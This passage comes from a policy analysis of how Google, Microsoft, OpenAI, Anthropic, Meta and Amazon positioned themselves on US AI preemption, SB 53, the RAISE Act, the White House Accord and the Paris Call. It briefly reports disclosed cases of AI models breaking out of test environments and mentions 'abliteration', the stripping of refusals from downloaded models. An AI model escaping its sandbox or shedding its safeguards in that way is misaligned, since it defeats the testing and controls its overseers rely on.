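The industry still needed Congress to override the states. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft. It would have required large developers to undergo an outside safety audit every six months and barred states from passing new AI rules for three years.

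ITI praised the draft. Four days before its publication, a dozen congressional aides had returned from a three-day trip to Austin, paid for by ITI's educational arm, where they met executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and others. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the aides included lawyers for the subcommittee that oversees AI. Nothing suggests that the trip changed the text, which must have been nearly finished by then. But it is a good example of how a company gains access through an association, since ITI is the named sponsor and Google appears only as one of the hosts.

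BSA was more measured. In January it asked for "preemption with precision" (MLex, *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'*), and in June it called the House draft a "strong basis" for talks (MLex, *US House AI framework draft offers 'strong basis' for talks, BSA says*). Its position again resembles Microsoft's in accepting a federal law with real duties in return for uniform rules.

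Obernolte introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties grow with the developer's size. These duties include model cards, risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. The word "new" leaves room to argue that laws already in force, such as SB 53, would survive.

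Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill, and CCIA was not among them. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won the House in November, and on the 19th Trahan announced that the bill would change to "floor preemption".

Suppose the federal law gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives it 72 hours. If the federal law is a ceiling, New York's deadline no longer applies and the developer has 15 days everywhere. If it is a floor, New York's deadline still applies, and a sensible developer will write one procedure that meets it. Ordinary conflict preemption, which applies even when a federal law doesn't mention preemption, would probably not remove New York's deadline, because a developer can obey both laws by meeting the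 shorter one. A floor therefore protects the public in states with weak laws but does much less for a company that wants a single set of rules.

### CCIA's campaign

CCIA has argued the industry's case in individual states as well as in Washington. It opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes these defeats and the estimate central to CCIA's campaign, that federal preemption would save the government about $600 billion by 2035.

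About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's chief economist expects because companies would adopt AI faster without state laws. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is also weak evidence about frontier rules. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and 131 that became law, and most of these concern the use of AI in hiring, media or public services. A hospital or a shop does not delay buying software because Google has to publish a safety framework in California. If state laws cost as much as CCIA estimates, nearly all of the cost must come from laws other than frontier rules, so the figure is no argument for overriding SB 53.

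On 1 December CCIA published a report on the spread of state AI laws, which Jones (2026) announced in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*. The same day its chief executive, Matt Schruers, debated a Republican legislator from Utah, Doug Fiefia, and a privacy advocate, Alan Butler. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," Schruers said. The question for him was whether the country had a harmonised approach. A federal floor would fall short of that test because it would not harmonise state laws.

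Schruers gave a good example of conflicting laws, in which some states require websites to verify users' ages while some laws restrict collecting the personal information needed to do so. A company cannot fully satisfy both by following the stricter rule. Frontier laws have not produced such a conflict. In the versions that Phillips-Robins and Singer compared, California's bill gave developers 15 days to report an incident and New York's gave them 72 hours, which creates duplicate work but no contradiction. That could change if, for instance, one state required developers to publish test results that another ordered them to keep secret.

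Fiefia thought states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state borders. His view on frontier models is close to the companies' position. But he objected to the federal bill's bar on new state rules, since it would stop legislators from responding if AI developed an unforeseen danger in the meantime. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the bill's original limit, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The panel also discussed compulsory audits. Schruers did not reject them, but he wanted lawmakers first to define what an audit would measure, perhaps using international standards.

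### What the companies say for themselves

In March 2025, Google asked in its own name for federal law to preempt state laws on frontier models, arguing in comments on the administration's planned AI strategy that these models are a matter of national security. In its June 2026 white paper, Google calls for a national system built around FARO but also says it has supported state frontier laws.

Google could prefer a federal rule and still accept modest state laws in its absence, as the prediction about procedural duties implies. Connecticut's law, which CCIA fought, covers many uses of AI, so Google could support a narrow law in one state and leave its association to oppose a broad one in another. But the committee listed Google as a supporter of the proposed ban in 2025. If that ban had become law in the form the House passed, no state could have enforced SB 53 or the RAISE Act until 2035.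 Google's support for state frontier laws therefore looks more like acceptance of laws it had failed to prevent than a settled preference.

Microsoft has said less about state laws. Humphries's remark is its clearest statement, and Smith's requests in 2026 concern federal and international rules. Microsoft can claim more consistency than Google on one point, because it proposed a demanding federal regime in 2023, before it complained about state laws. Asking for one strict rule is different from asking for ten years without rules, though either would spare a company from complying with fifty sets of state requirements.

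The companies' case for a single set of rules has some merit. Frontier models are the same in every state, and a state cannot keep a dangerous one outside its borders. Few states can hire people who know how to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. CCIA adds that differing definitions of an AI product confuse developers and that small firms may withdraw from states where compliance is too costly. The point about small firms is weak against frontier rules, which exempt them, but much stronger against broad laws like Connecticut's.

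The industry also learned in the summer of 2026 that a federal government without rules can be worse for business than state laws. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the limits on OpenAI's launch, AI executives told Politico that the administration's improvised control did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. Many of them had backed Trump because he promised to leave AI alone. That experience gives companies a reason to offer audits and incident reports in exchange for preemption, a trade few would have proposed in 2025.

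### Lobbying money and political donations

Federal law requires companies that lobby to report their spending every quarter, along with the subjects and bills they discussed. They do not have to say which side they took or how much they spent on each bill. Microsoft's filings cover computing, trade, tax, telecommunications, the electricity grid, government purchasing and health technology. congress.wiki, a site that compiles the filings, divides each amount equally among the subjects listed, which is as reasonable as any other method, but the resulting figures are guesses.

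In 2025, Meta disclosed about $26 million in federal lobbying spending. Google and Microsoft disclosed roughly $10 million to $15 million each, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Alphabet's revenue that year was about thirty times OpenAI's, but it spent at most about five times as much on lobbying. This fits the prediction that diversified firms make less effort relative to their size, although the prediction was about frontier rules and these totals cover lobbying on all issues.

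Google's total may also be too low. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog critical of large technology companies, found that Google uses a legal strategy that keeps its executives' lobbying out of its federal reports (Campaign for Accountability, *TTP Report*, 2025). If the chief executive meets senators about preemption, the cost may not appear anywhere.

The companies differ more in their donations than in their lobbying. *The United States*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates corporations, lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI as each giving $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Anthropic is not among the donors it names. According to its *Public policy engagement* page, Microsoft does not use company money to support candidates or buy political advertisements, and it forbids its trade associations to spend its dues on them. Google has the same rule for associations and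 had bought no election advertisements itself by February 2026, though it gives corporate money to state candidates and political committees. Both companies run committees that collect donations from employees.

Other AI companies have been far more open than Google and Microsoft about spending on elections to shape AI policy. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own political committees, chiefly to influence state elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given large sums of his own money to Leading the Future, a committee that supports candidates who favour light national rules over state ones. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. That donation was larger than what either Google or Microsoft spent on federal lobbying on all subjects in a year.

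### Why leave it to associations

One explanation is that Google and Microsoft save their political influence for subjects that matter more to them. But Google put its name to a measure that 99 senators voted against, which is the opposite of what this explanation would predict. Google's history does fit the explanation, since it hired 12 lobbying firms within days of learning that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating its search business in 2011, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. A company that needs goodwill in an antitrust case has little to gain from publicly backing such an unpopular measure.

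The free-rider problem that Olson described applies more to preemption than to most rules, because preemption would benefit every company that uses AI in more than one state, including those that never lobbied. De Figueiredo and Tiller found that large firms turn to associations in such cases. Dues solve part of the problem because each member pays something. Microsoft paid $650,000 for a year of lobbying by 20 associations on all subjects, which suggests that it was not subsidizing the small members, at least financially.

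The weakest of the three explanations is that the companies have no strong view. Google and Microsoft have both asked for one national rule, and Google has written a detailed plan for it. They may well be indifferent to a particular state bill, but that suggests a more ordinary reason for using associations. With more than a thousand AI bills in a year, no company wants to send its own staff to every hearing, and an association that already has lobbyists in the state capitals can do it cheaply. This probably accounts for most of the letters against state bills. The campaign for the ban in Congress concerned a single vote that mattered greatly to a handful of firms, so there the companies more likely used associations to avoid standing out.

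## Which voluntary agreements each company signed

A public pledge commits a company by name, unlike a position argued through a trade association. From 2023 to 2025, Google and Microsoft signed the same main pledges on frontier AI. Their choices differed in the autumn of 2026, when Google but not Microsoft signed an accord at the White House, and Microsoft but not Google signed a declaration in Paris.

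### Pledges that both companies signed

On 21 July 2023 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the start-up Inflection made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased models against theft and to develop ways of marking AI-made sound and images. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. Microsoft made additional promises that day, including one to argue for a national registry of high-risk AI systems.

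On July 26, 2023, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, whose members share safety research and practices. The forum has no power over its members. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google and Microsoft were among sixteen companies that promised to publish safety frameworks for their frontier models.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI differs from other voluntary agreements because it is tied to a binding law, the AI Act. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the Act's duties on these models began. Following the Code is an accepted way to show compliance with the Act, but companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

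The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Every signer fills in a standard form describing its model, keeps its web crawlers away from paywalled pages and respects websites that opt out of training. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Their developers must assess the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and normally let independent evaluators test it. Deadlines for reporting a serious incident range from two days, if it disrupts critical infrastructure, to 15 days for lesser harms.

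One clause in the copyright chapter encourages companies that also run a search engine, in practice mainly Google and Microsoft, to make sure that websites opting out of AI training do not suffer in their search results. Because the clause only encourages this, it places little burden on Google unless the Commission later makes it compulsory.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and about twenty others signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI by the start of August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

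Google signed with reservations. On 30 July Kent Walker wrote that the Act and the Code might slow Europe's development and use of AI, citing departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets. Microsoft published no comparable list. Brad Smith told Reuters on 18 July that the company would probably sign but needed to read the documents first, and that it welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. Neither signature is strong evidence of enthusiasm, because refusing would have left both companies with the same duties and less certainty about how to meet them.

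### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, takes its name from the term President Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports in Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was its main author. The idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg discussed it with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before a White House lunch on AI, and Huang helped gather support among the guests.

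Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk. Under the Accord, as webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out, each company adopts "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from breaking into other systems.
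2. A team inside the company checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the same thing.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause about breaking into systems follows recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of cases in which their models reached beyond a test environment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

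Pichai compared the four layers to the financial controls of large corporations, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). The comparison is apt, since a listed company also has internal controls over its accounts, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But American law has enforced the corporate arrangement since the Enron scandal, while the Accord has no inspector and no penalty. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, executives certify the accounts personally, a public board inspects the auditors, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

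The outside auditor also judges only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. As with the yearly audit in Google's FARO plan, a developer could still pass by faithfully carrying out a badly designed test. A company may hire an "evaluator" instead and could choose one who would test the model directly, but it doesn't have to. The four layers do not include publishing the result.

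Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "all self-regulating". He spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch the industry but did not settle its members or powers. The signers agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Pichai said publicly that he signed because the industry had to address the risks and the president had asked it "to step up". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch, but neither company signed, and neither appears to have publicly explained why. Microsoft is unlikely to have objected to outside evaluators, because Smith had told Bloomberg six days earlier that he supported them.

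### The Paris Call

Six weeks later President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a partly online meeting of about 50 people to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the ten companies that signed on 9 November: Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, the Canadian developer Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs (image models), Synthesia (video), Domyn and Sakana AI. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and four research and policy groups also signed.

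The list of signatories was still open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. Google is on neither list, and no public explanation from Google has been found. Meta and China also stayed away, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States did not sign either, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

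The declaration is longer than the Accord and commits developers to more, in looser language. Developers "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". They also commit to building ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment therefore applies before release, a period that Google's FARO plan leaves to the developer's own framework. Developers also promise to support independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that currently gives evaluators no access could argue that this is its existing practice.

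The strongest promise is "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Its requirements vary by country. The United States has no binding federal standards for frontier models, so an American company could keep this promise at home without doing anything new.

Signers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. On incident reporting, they recognised only "the value of strengthening" existing arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Developers acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", altering a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, but made no specific promises about it. Governments recognised a need to clarify who is liable for large-scale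 damage and promised safe channels for whistleblowers.

| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Dangers named | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, models that hack | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control |
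| Outside check | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls | Independent evaluators examine models, "where appropriate" |
| Shutdown | Not among the four layers | For models the developer controls, including in training and internal use |
| Publication | Not among the four layers | Known risks and non-sensitive test findings |
| Board | Committee of independent directors | "Independent oversight", with no form specified |
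| Penalty | None | None |

### Why the two companies parted

The explanations below are guesses because no reasons were stated, though some are more likely than others given the two texts and their lists of signers.

One possible reason Microsoft did not sign the Accord at the White House is that it did not count as a frontier developer. The Accord is for companies "training and deploying frontier models". Microsoft deploys such models on an enormous scale, but Copilot has relied mostly on models that OpenAI trained. Amazon, likewise, is better known for hosting Claude than for its own models. If so, the two cloud companies left the pledge to the developers they have invested in, OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which signed. Nvidia fits this explanation less well because it signed but mainly sells chips. However, Huang had helped to organise the Accord and could hardly have declined to sign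 it.

A larger problem with this explanation is that Microsoft co-founded the Frontier Model Forum and made promises in Seoul as a frontier developer. The Paris Call assigns responsibility to each company "based on their role", so Microsoft could have signed it as a host and seller of models, but it could have read the Accord just as generously. The explanation also doesn't account for Google's absence from Paris, because Google clearly develops frontier models.

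Microsoft's decision to sign the Paris Call fits its dependence on European customers quite well. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market in June, Smith spent months reassuring foreign buyers about supply, and joining a declaration signed by the French, Dutch and Canadian governments was an easy way to reassure them further. But Google needs these markets too, as Alphabet earned 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The difference may lie in who the customers are. A hotel in Lyon that buys search advertisements will not ask whether Google signed, whereas a French ministry choosing office software might. European customers may have encouraged Microsoft to sign, but they did not force cloud companies to do so, since Amazon sells cloud services to the same ministries and hospitals and did not sign.

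Google's relations with the American administration explain its choices better. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia were the four companies that signed the Accord but not the Paris Call. They took the same side as their own government, which had also declined to sign the statement of an earlier AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Google has antitrust cases with the Justice Department and many federal contracts, and the Accord let its chief executive do what the president asked while giving up almost nothing.

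OpenAI and Anthropic signed both texts, which is evidence against this explanation. Anthropic had little goodwill left to lose in Washington, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", but OpenAI had plenty to lose. Bessent's presence in Paris also suggests that the White House did not regard the meeting as hostile. Three weeks later, Demis Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact. The explanation does not work for Microsoft, because a company anxious to please Trump would have signed a one-page text that he was about to call a constitution.

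The contents of the texts may offer a simpler explanation. The Accord's outside auditor, who checks that a company's own process works, is close to the auditor in Google's June proposal. The Paris Call's shutdown clause and national oversight are closer to what Smith was asking for in October. Each company therefore signed the text nearer to its own plan. This accounts for both signatures and partly for Google's absence from the Paris Call. Microsoft's absence from the Accord is the hardest of the four decisions to explain, because the Accord asks for nothing that Microsoft had opposed. Short notice may have played a part, since Zuckerberg circulated the draft only days after the dinner and a company's directors might expect to see a promise about board committees first.

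### What the promises are worth

Critics object that companies can break either agreement without consequence. In the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, cites the hacking incidents as a reason not to put so much faith in self-policing, since the consequences will grow as models improve. According to the same article, the companies were already doing some of what the Accord asks, or had promised to. The 2023 commitments, for example, included outside testing. The French safety group CeSIA similarly thought the Paris Call was too weak. The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limit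 on risk above which a developer would have to stop.

Signers of the Accord mostly conceded the point and replied that it was a first step. Zuckerberg called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", and Amodei also called it a start, adding that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Trump defended it on commercial grounds, telling reporters that companies would behave because "their companies are at stake", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. That is true of an accident that customers can see and trace to one company, but much less so of a test that a company quietly skipped.

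The reply would be more persuasive if earlier voluntary agreements had led to legislation. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues, and more than three years later Congress has passed none. Some of the signers in Paris were governments, though, and they can turn a promise into law.

A voluntary promise can become enforceable without a new law. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If Google wrote the four layers into its published framework, skipping the outside audit would break that law. The same would apply to Microsoft's Paris promises for any frontier model it trains itself. Signing alone does not make a promise enforceable, and neither text requires a company to add its promises to its framework.

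## Comparison with firms that mainly sell models

California's SB 53, which can make a developer's published promises enforceable, is also a good test of how diversified firms behave. It put procedural duties on a few large developers and left out SB 1047's open-ended liability, shutdown clause and checks on cloud customers. New York's RAISE Act is a second test, because legislators passed a strict version and then rewrote it to resemble SB 53. Google's and Microsoft's positions are more informative when compared with those of Amazon and Meta, which are also diversified, and of OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell models.

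### SB 53 and its nine opponents

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the bill's registered supporters and opponents in its analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. The 56 entries in support are mostly unions, children's groups and AI safety organisations, and Anthropic is the only one of the six companies among them. All nine opponents are associations. Five opposed the bill outright, including Chamber of Progress and a "Business Software Association", presumably BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four, including CCIA, TechNet and the state's chamber of commerce, would have accepted it with changes. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest amendments.

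Those amendments had given opponents large concessions. Legislators dropped outside audits, which would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Instead of publishing risk assessments of models that only their own staff use, developers would send the state confidential summaries. According to San Francisco Public Press, another late change leaves warnings about stolen models of little use, because developers must report a theft only if it causes death or injury.

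CCIA, TechNet and the chamber complained most about the revenue threshold. They argued that a small company can build a dangerous model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown, and that the law's coverage should depend on a model's risk. This is a fair point about safety, though it fits a little awkwardly with the 2024 complaint that SB 1047 would hurt small companies. The argument also favors diversified firms. SB 53 counts the revenue of the whole company and its affiliates, so Amazon's retail revenue would make it a "large" developer with its first frontier model, while a start-up with an equally capable model and no sales would not be one. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto had warned that such thresholds might catch "massive, established companies in other industries" that were only trying out AI.

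The three associations also wanted 60 days to correct a mistake before any fine, and more flexibility on the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents.

KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53. In a letter to legislators, Anthropic said it preferred a federal law but argued that AI would keep advancing in the meantime. It also argued that SB 53 would formalise practices that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed, and would stop competition from eroding them. The company spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, according to San Francisco Public Press.

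Two other companies, Meta and OpenAI, came close to taking a side on SB 53. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company supported regulation that balances guardrails with innovation, and that the bill was "a step in that direction" with room for improvement (*Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*). OpenAI wrote to Newsom without naming the bill, but warned against "duplication and inconsistencies" between sets of rules (*California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*). Google, Microsoft and Amazon appear on neither side of the committee's list. Nine months later, Google claimed in its FARO paper to have supported state frontier laws.

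### The RAISE Act, before and after

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any company that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train models, regardless of revenue. It barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

BSA, CCIA, SIIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress all signed a joint letter against the RAISE Act, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. None of the six companies signed it. The most visible campaign came from the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000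 on digital advertising against the act and other New York bills. Nearly $60,000 went to Google for advertisements about the RAISE Act.

Before the signing, Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Governor Hochul had proposed replacing the bill's entire text with SB 53's. The legislature later adopted most of this, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that revenue replaced computing as the test of a large developer. The amended law no longer bars unsafe releases, and it caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but most reports are now due only after harm has occurred.

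OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when Hochul signed the Act, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, still preferred a federal standard but called the match between the two states "a big step in the right direction". Tech:NYC (2025), the city's technology association, welcomed the Act for the same reason. By then the companies knew that the strictest parts would be removed, so their support is weak evidence of what they thought of the bill the legislature had passed in June.

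Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). They evidently cared about the bill, but their spending does not show what they wanted from it.

### Six companies and seven measures

The table records what each company has said or signed in its own name. For the state bills, it includes positions taken up to the governor's decision. "Mixed" means a company has praised a measure without backing it, backed only part of it, or given conflicting signals. "No public position" means the committee records and press coverage don't show the company itself taking a side. Companies that didn't sign a pledge are also marked this way, since none of them explained why.

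| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposed | No public position | No public position | Opposed | Opposed | Mixed | The Markup on Google, Microsoft and Meta; OpenAI's and Anthropic's own letters |
| SB 53 | No public position | No public position | No public position | Mixed | Mixed | Supported | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection; TechCrunch on Meta; *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* on OpenAI |
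| RAISE Act | No public position | No public position | No public position | No public position | Supported | Supported | IAPP on OpenAI and Anthropic; R Street Institute for the opponents |
| Preemption | Supported | Mixed | No public position | Supported | Mixed | Opposed, unless the federal law is as strict as its own plan | Senate Commerce Committee on Google and Meta; Fred Humphries for Microsoft; Pielemeier and colleagues on OpenAI and Anthropic |
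| Government power to block a release | Mixed | Supported | No public position | Opposed | Mixed | Supported | Pielemeier and colleagues; Hassabis's essay for Google; Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) on Amazon |
| White House Accord | Supported | No public position | No public position | Supported | Supported | Supported | Basu |
| Paris Call | No public position | Supported | No public position | No public position | Supported | Supported | Prime Minister of Canada |

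Several cells in the table required judgement. Microsoft wrote to California's lawmakers about SB 1047, but nobody has published the letter. Google is marked "mixed" because its paper gives no one the power to stop a release, while Hassabis wanted a test that models must pass. Microsoft is marked "supported" on blocking releases because of its 2023 licensing plan, which Smith partly revived in October 2026. Only anonymous sources have said that Amazon lobbied for the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

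The clearest difference between the two types of company is how often they took a public position. The four diversified firms have no public position in 16 of their 28 cells in the table, while the two firms that mainly sell models have one in all 14 of theirs. Without the two pledges, the diversified firms have no position in 11 of 20 cells, and the other two still have one in all 10. Companies of the same type did not always agree on the rules themselves. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 alongside Google and Meta, and Microsoft and Anthropic favoured a power to block releases, while Meta opposed it.

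### The predictions against the record

The first prediction was that diversified firms would resist duties on cloud hosts and deployers. In the table, only SB 1047 tests this, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act put duties on hosts. As predicted, Google opposed SB 1047, which included cloud checks, and did not publicly oppose SB 53, which left them out. But OpenAI, which had no cloud business to protect, softened in the same way. SB 53 also dropped the liability provisions and the shutdown clause, so it is impossible to tell which change mattered. Microsoft offered customer checks in 2023, and Google and Microsoft both lobbied for deployer duties in Brussels, which counts against the prediction.

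Diversified firms were also predicted to accept procedural duties. None of the four opposed SB 53 in its own name, and Meta partly praised it. However, the associations they pay opposed it even after the amendments, and a company that really accepted the bill could have registered its support, as Anthropic did. The more telling part of the prediction was that open-ended liability would put off diversified firms sooner than pure developers. It put off Google, Meta and OpenAI, while Anthropic leaned towards the bill that contained it. Only one of the two pure developers therefore behaved as predicted, which is poor support.

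The prediction about uniform rules fits the evidence better. Google and Meta backed a ban on state laws that included no federal rules to replace them. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law matches its own proposals, and OpenAI now calls for "reverse federalism", in which state laws lead up to a national standard. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, OpenAI would leave child safety, energy and education to the states, and it wants every state law to require a safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. SB 53 doesn't require the audits, because legislators removed them. All these companies would like one federal law, but the pure developers ask for more in exchange. However, OpenAI was preparing a push against state laws in August 2025, so it has differed from Google and Meta on this for about a year at most.

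The record on the two bills fits the prediction about speaking through associations well. Every registered opponent of SB 53 was an association, and Anthropic, the one company that took a formal side, supported the bill. Google and Microsoft use their own names when they propose something, as with FARO and the 2023 blueprint. They seem to leave much of the opposing to others, though Google sent its own letter against SB 1047. OpenAI has kept its name out of a dispute in another way. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund Leading the Future, which attacked the RAISE Act's sponsor weeks before OpenAI welcomed the Act.

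The last prediction, that diversified firms would make less public effort relative to their size, fits the empty cells better than it fits the spending. If Alphabet concentrated its New York lobbying on frontier bills, it was not neglecting the subject there. San Francisco Public Press reports that Meta put $65 million into two political committees, mostly to support candidates in California who favour the technology industry. That is far more than the $20 million Anthropic gave to a group that supports candidates on the other side, though Meta's revenue is also much larger.

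### OpenAI, Meta and Amazon

OpenAI is the hardest company for the business explanation to account for, because it mainly sells models yet opposed SB 1047 in much the same terms as Google. Across the three state bills, its position went from opposed to mixed to supportive, and much of that shift reflects changes in the bills. SB 53 removed the liability that OpenAI would have faced under SB 1047, and Hochul's rewrite removed the bar on unsafe releases from the RAISE Act. OpenAI could therefore have taken all three positions without changing its views.

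Meta is one of the loudest of the six, which counts against the idea that having other large businesses makes a company quiet. In a long essay, Zuckerberg rejects government review before release and argues that a delay of even a month could make the United States lose its lead. He would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Pielemeier and colleagues note that the essay does not mention outside audits, although the Accord he helped write includes an outside audit. Meta has no large public cloud business, so it has few corporate customers who would ask why it is fighting regulators. It has also given away models that it cannot recall, so a rule on releases threatens it much more than it threatens Microsoft.

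Amazon is most like Microsoft and Google in the relevant businesses, since it rents out computing power, trains its own models and owns part of Anthropic, but it has said the least in the safety debate. Sina reported that its first public statement came on 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Amazon wanted rigorous testing before release and did not join his call.

A company that is silent in public may still have influence in private. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a source who told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who voiced concerns about the security of Anthropic's newest models in the week that Washington restricted them. If the source is right, Jassy warned about products that Amazon both sold and partly owned. The formula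 would not have predicted this, since the withdrawal cost Amazon sales and could have reduced the value of its stake, so a security worry is a better explanation.

### Google against Microsoft

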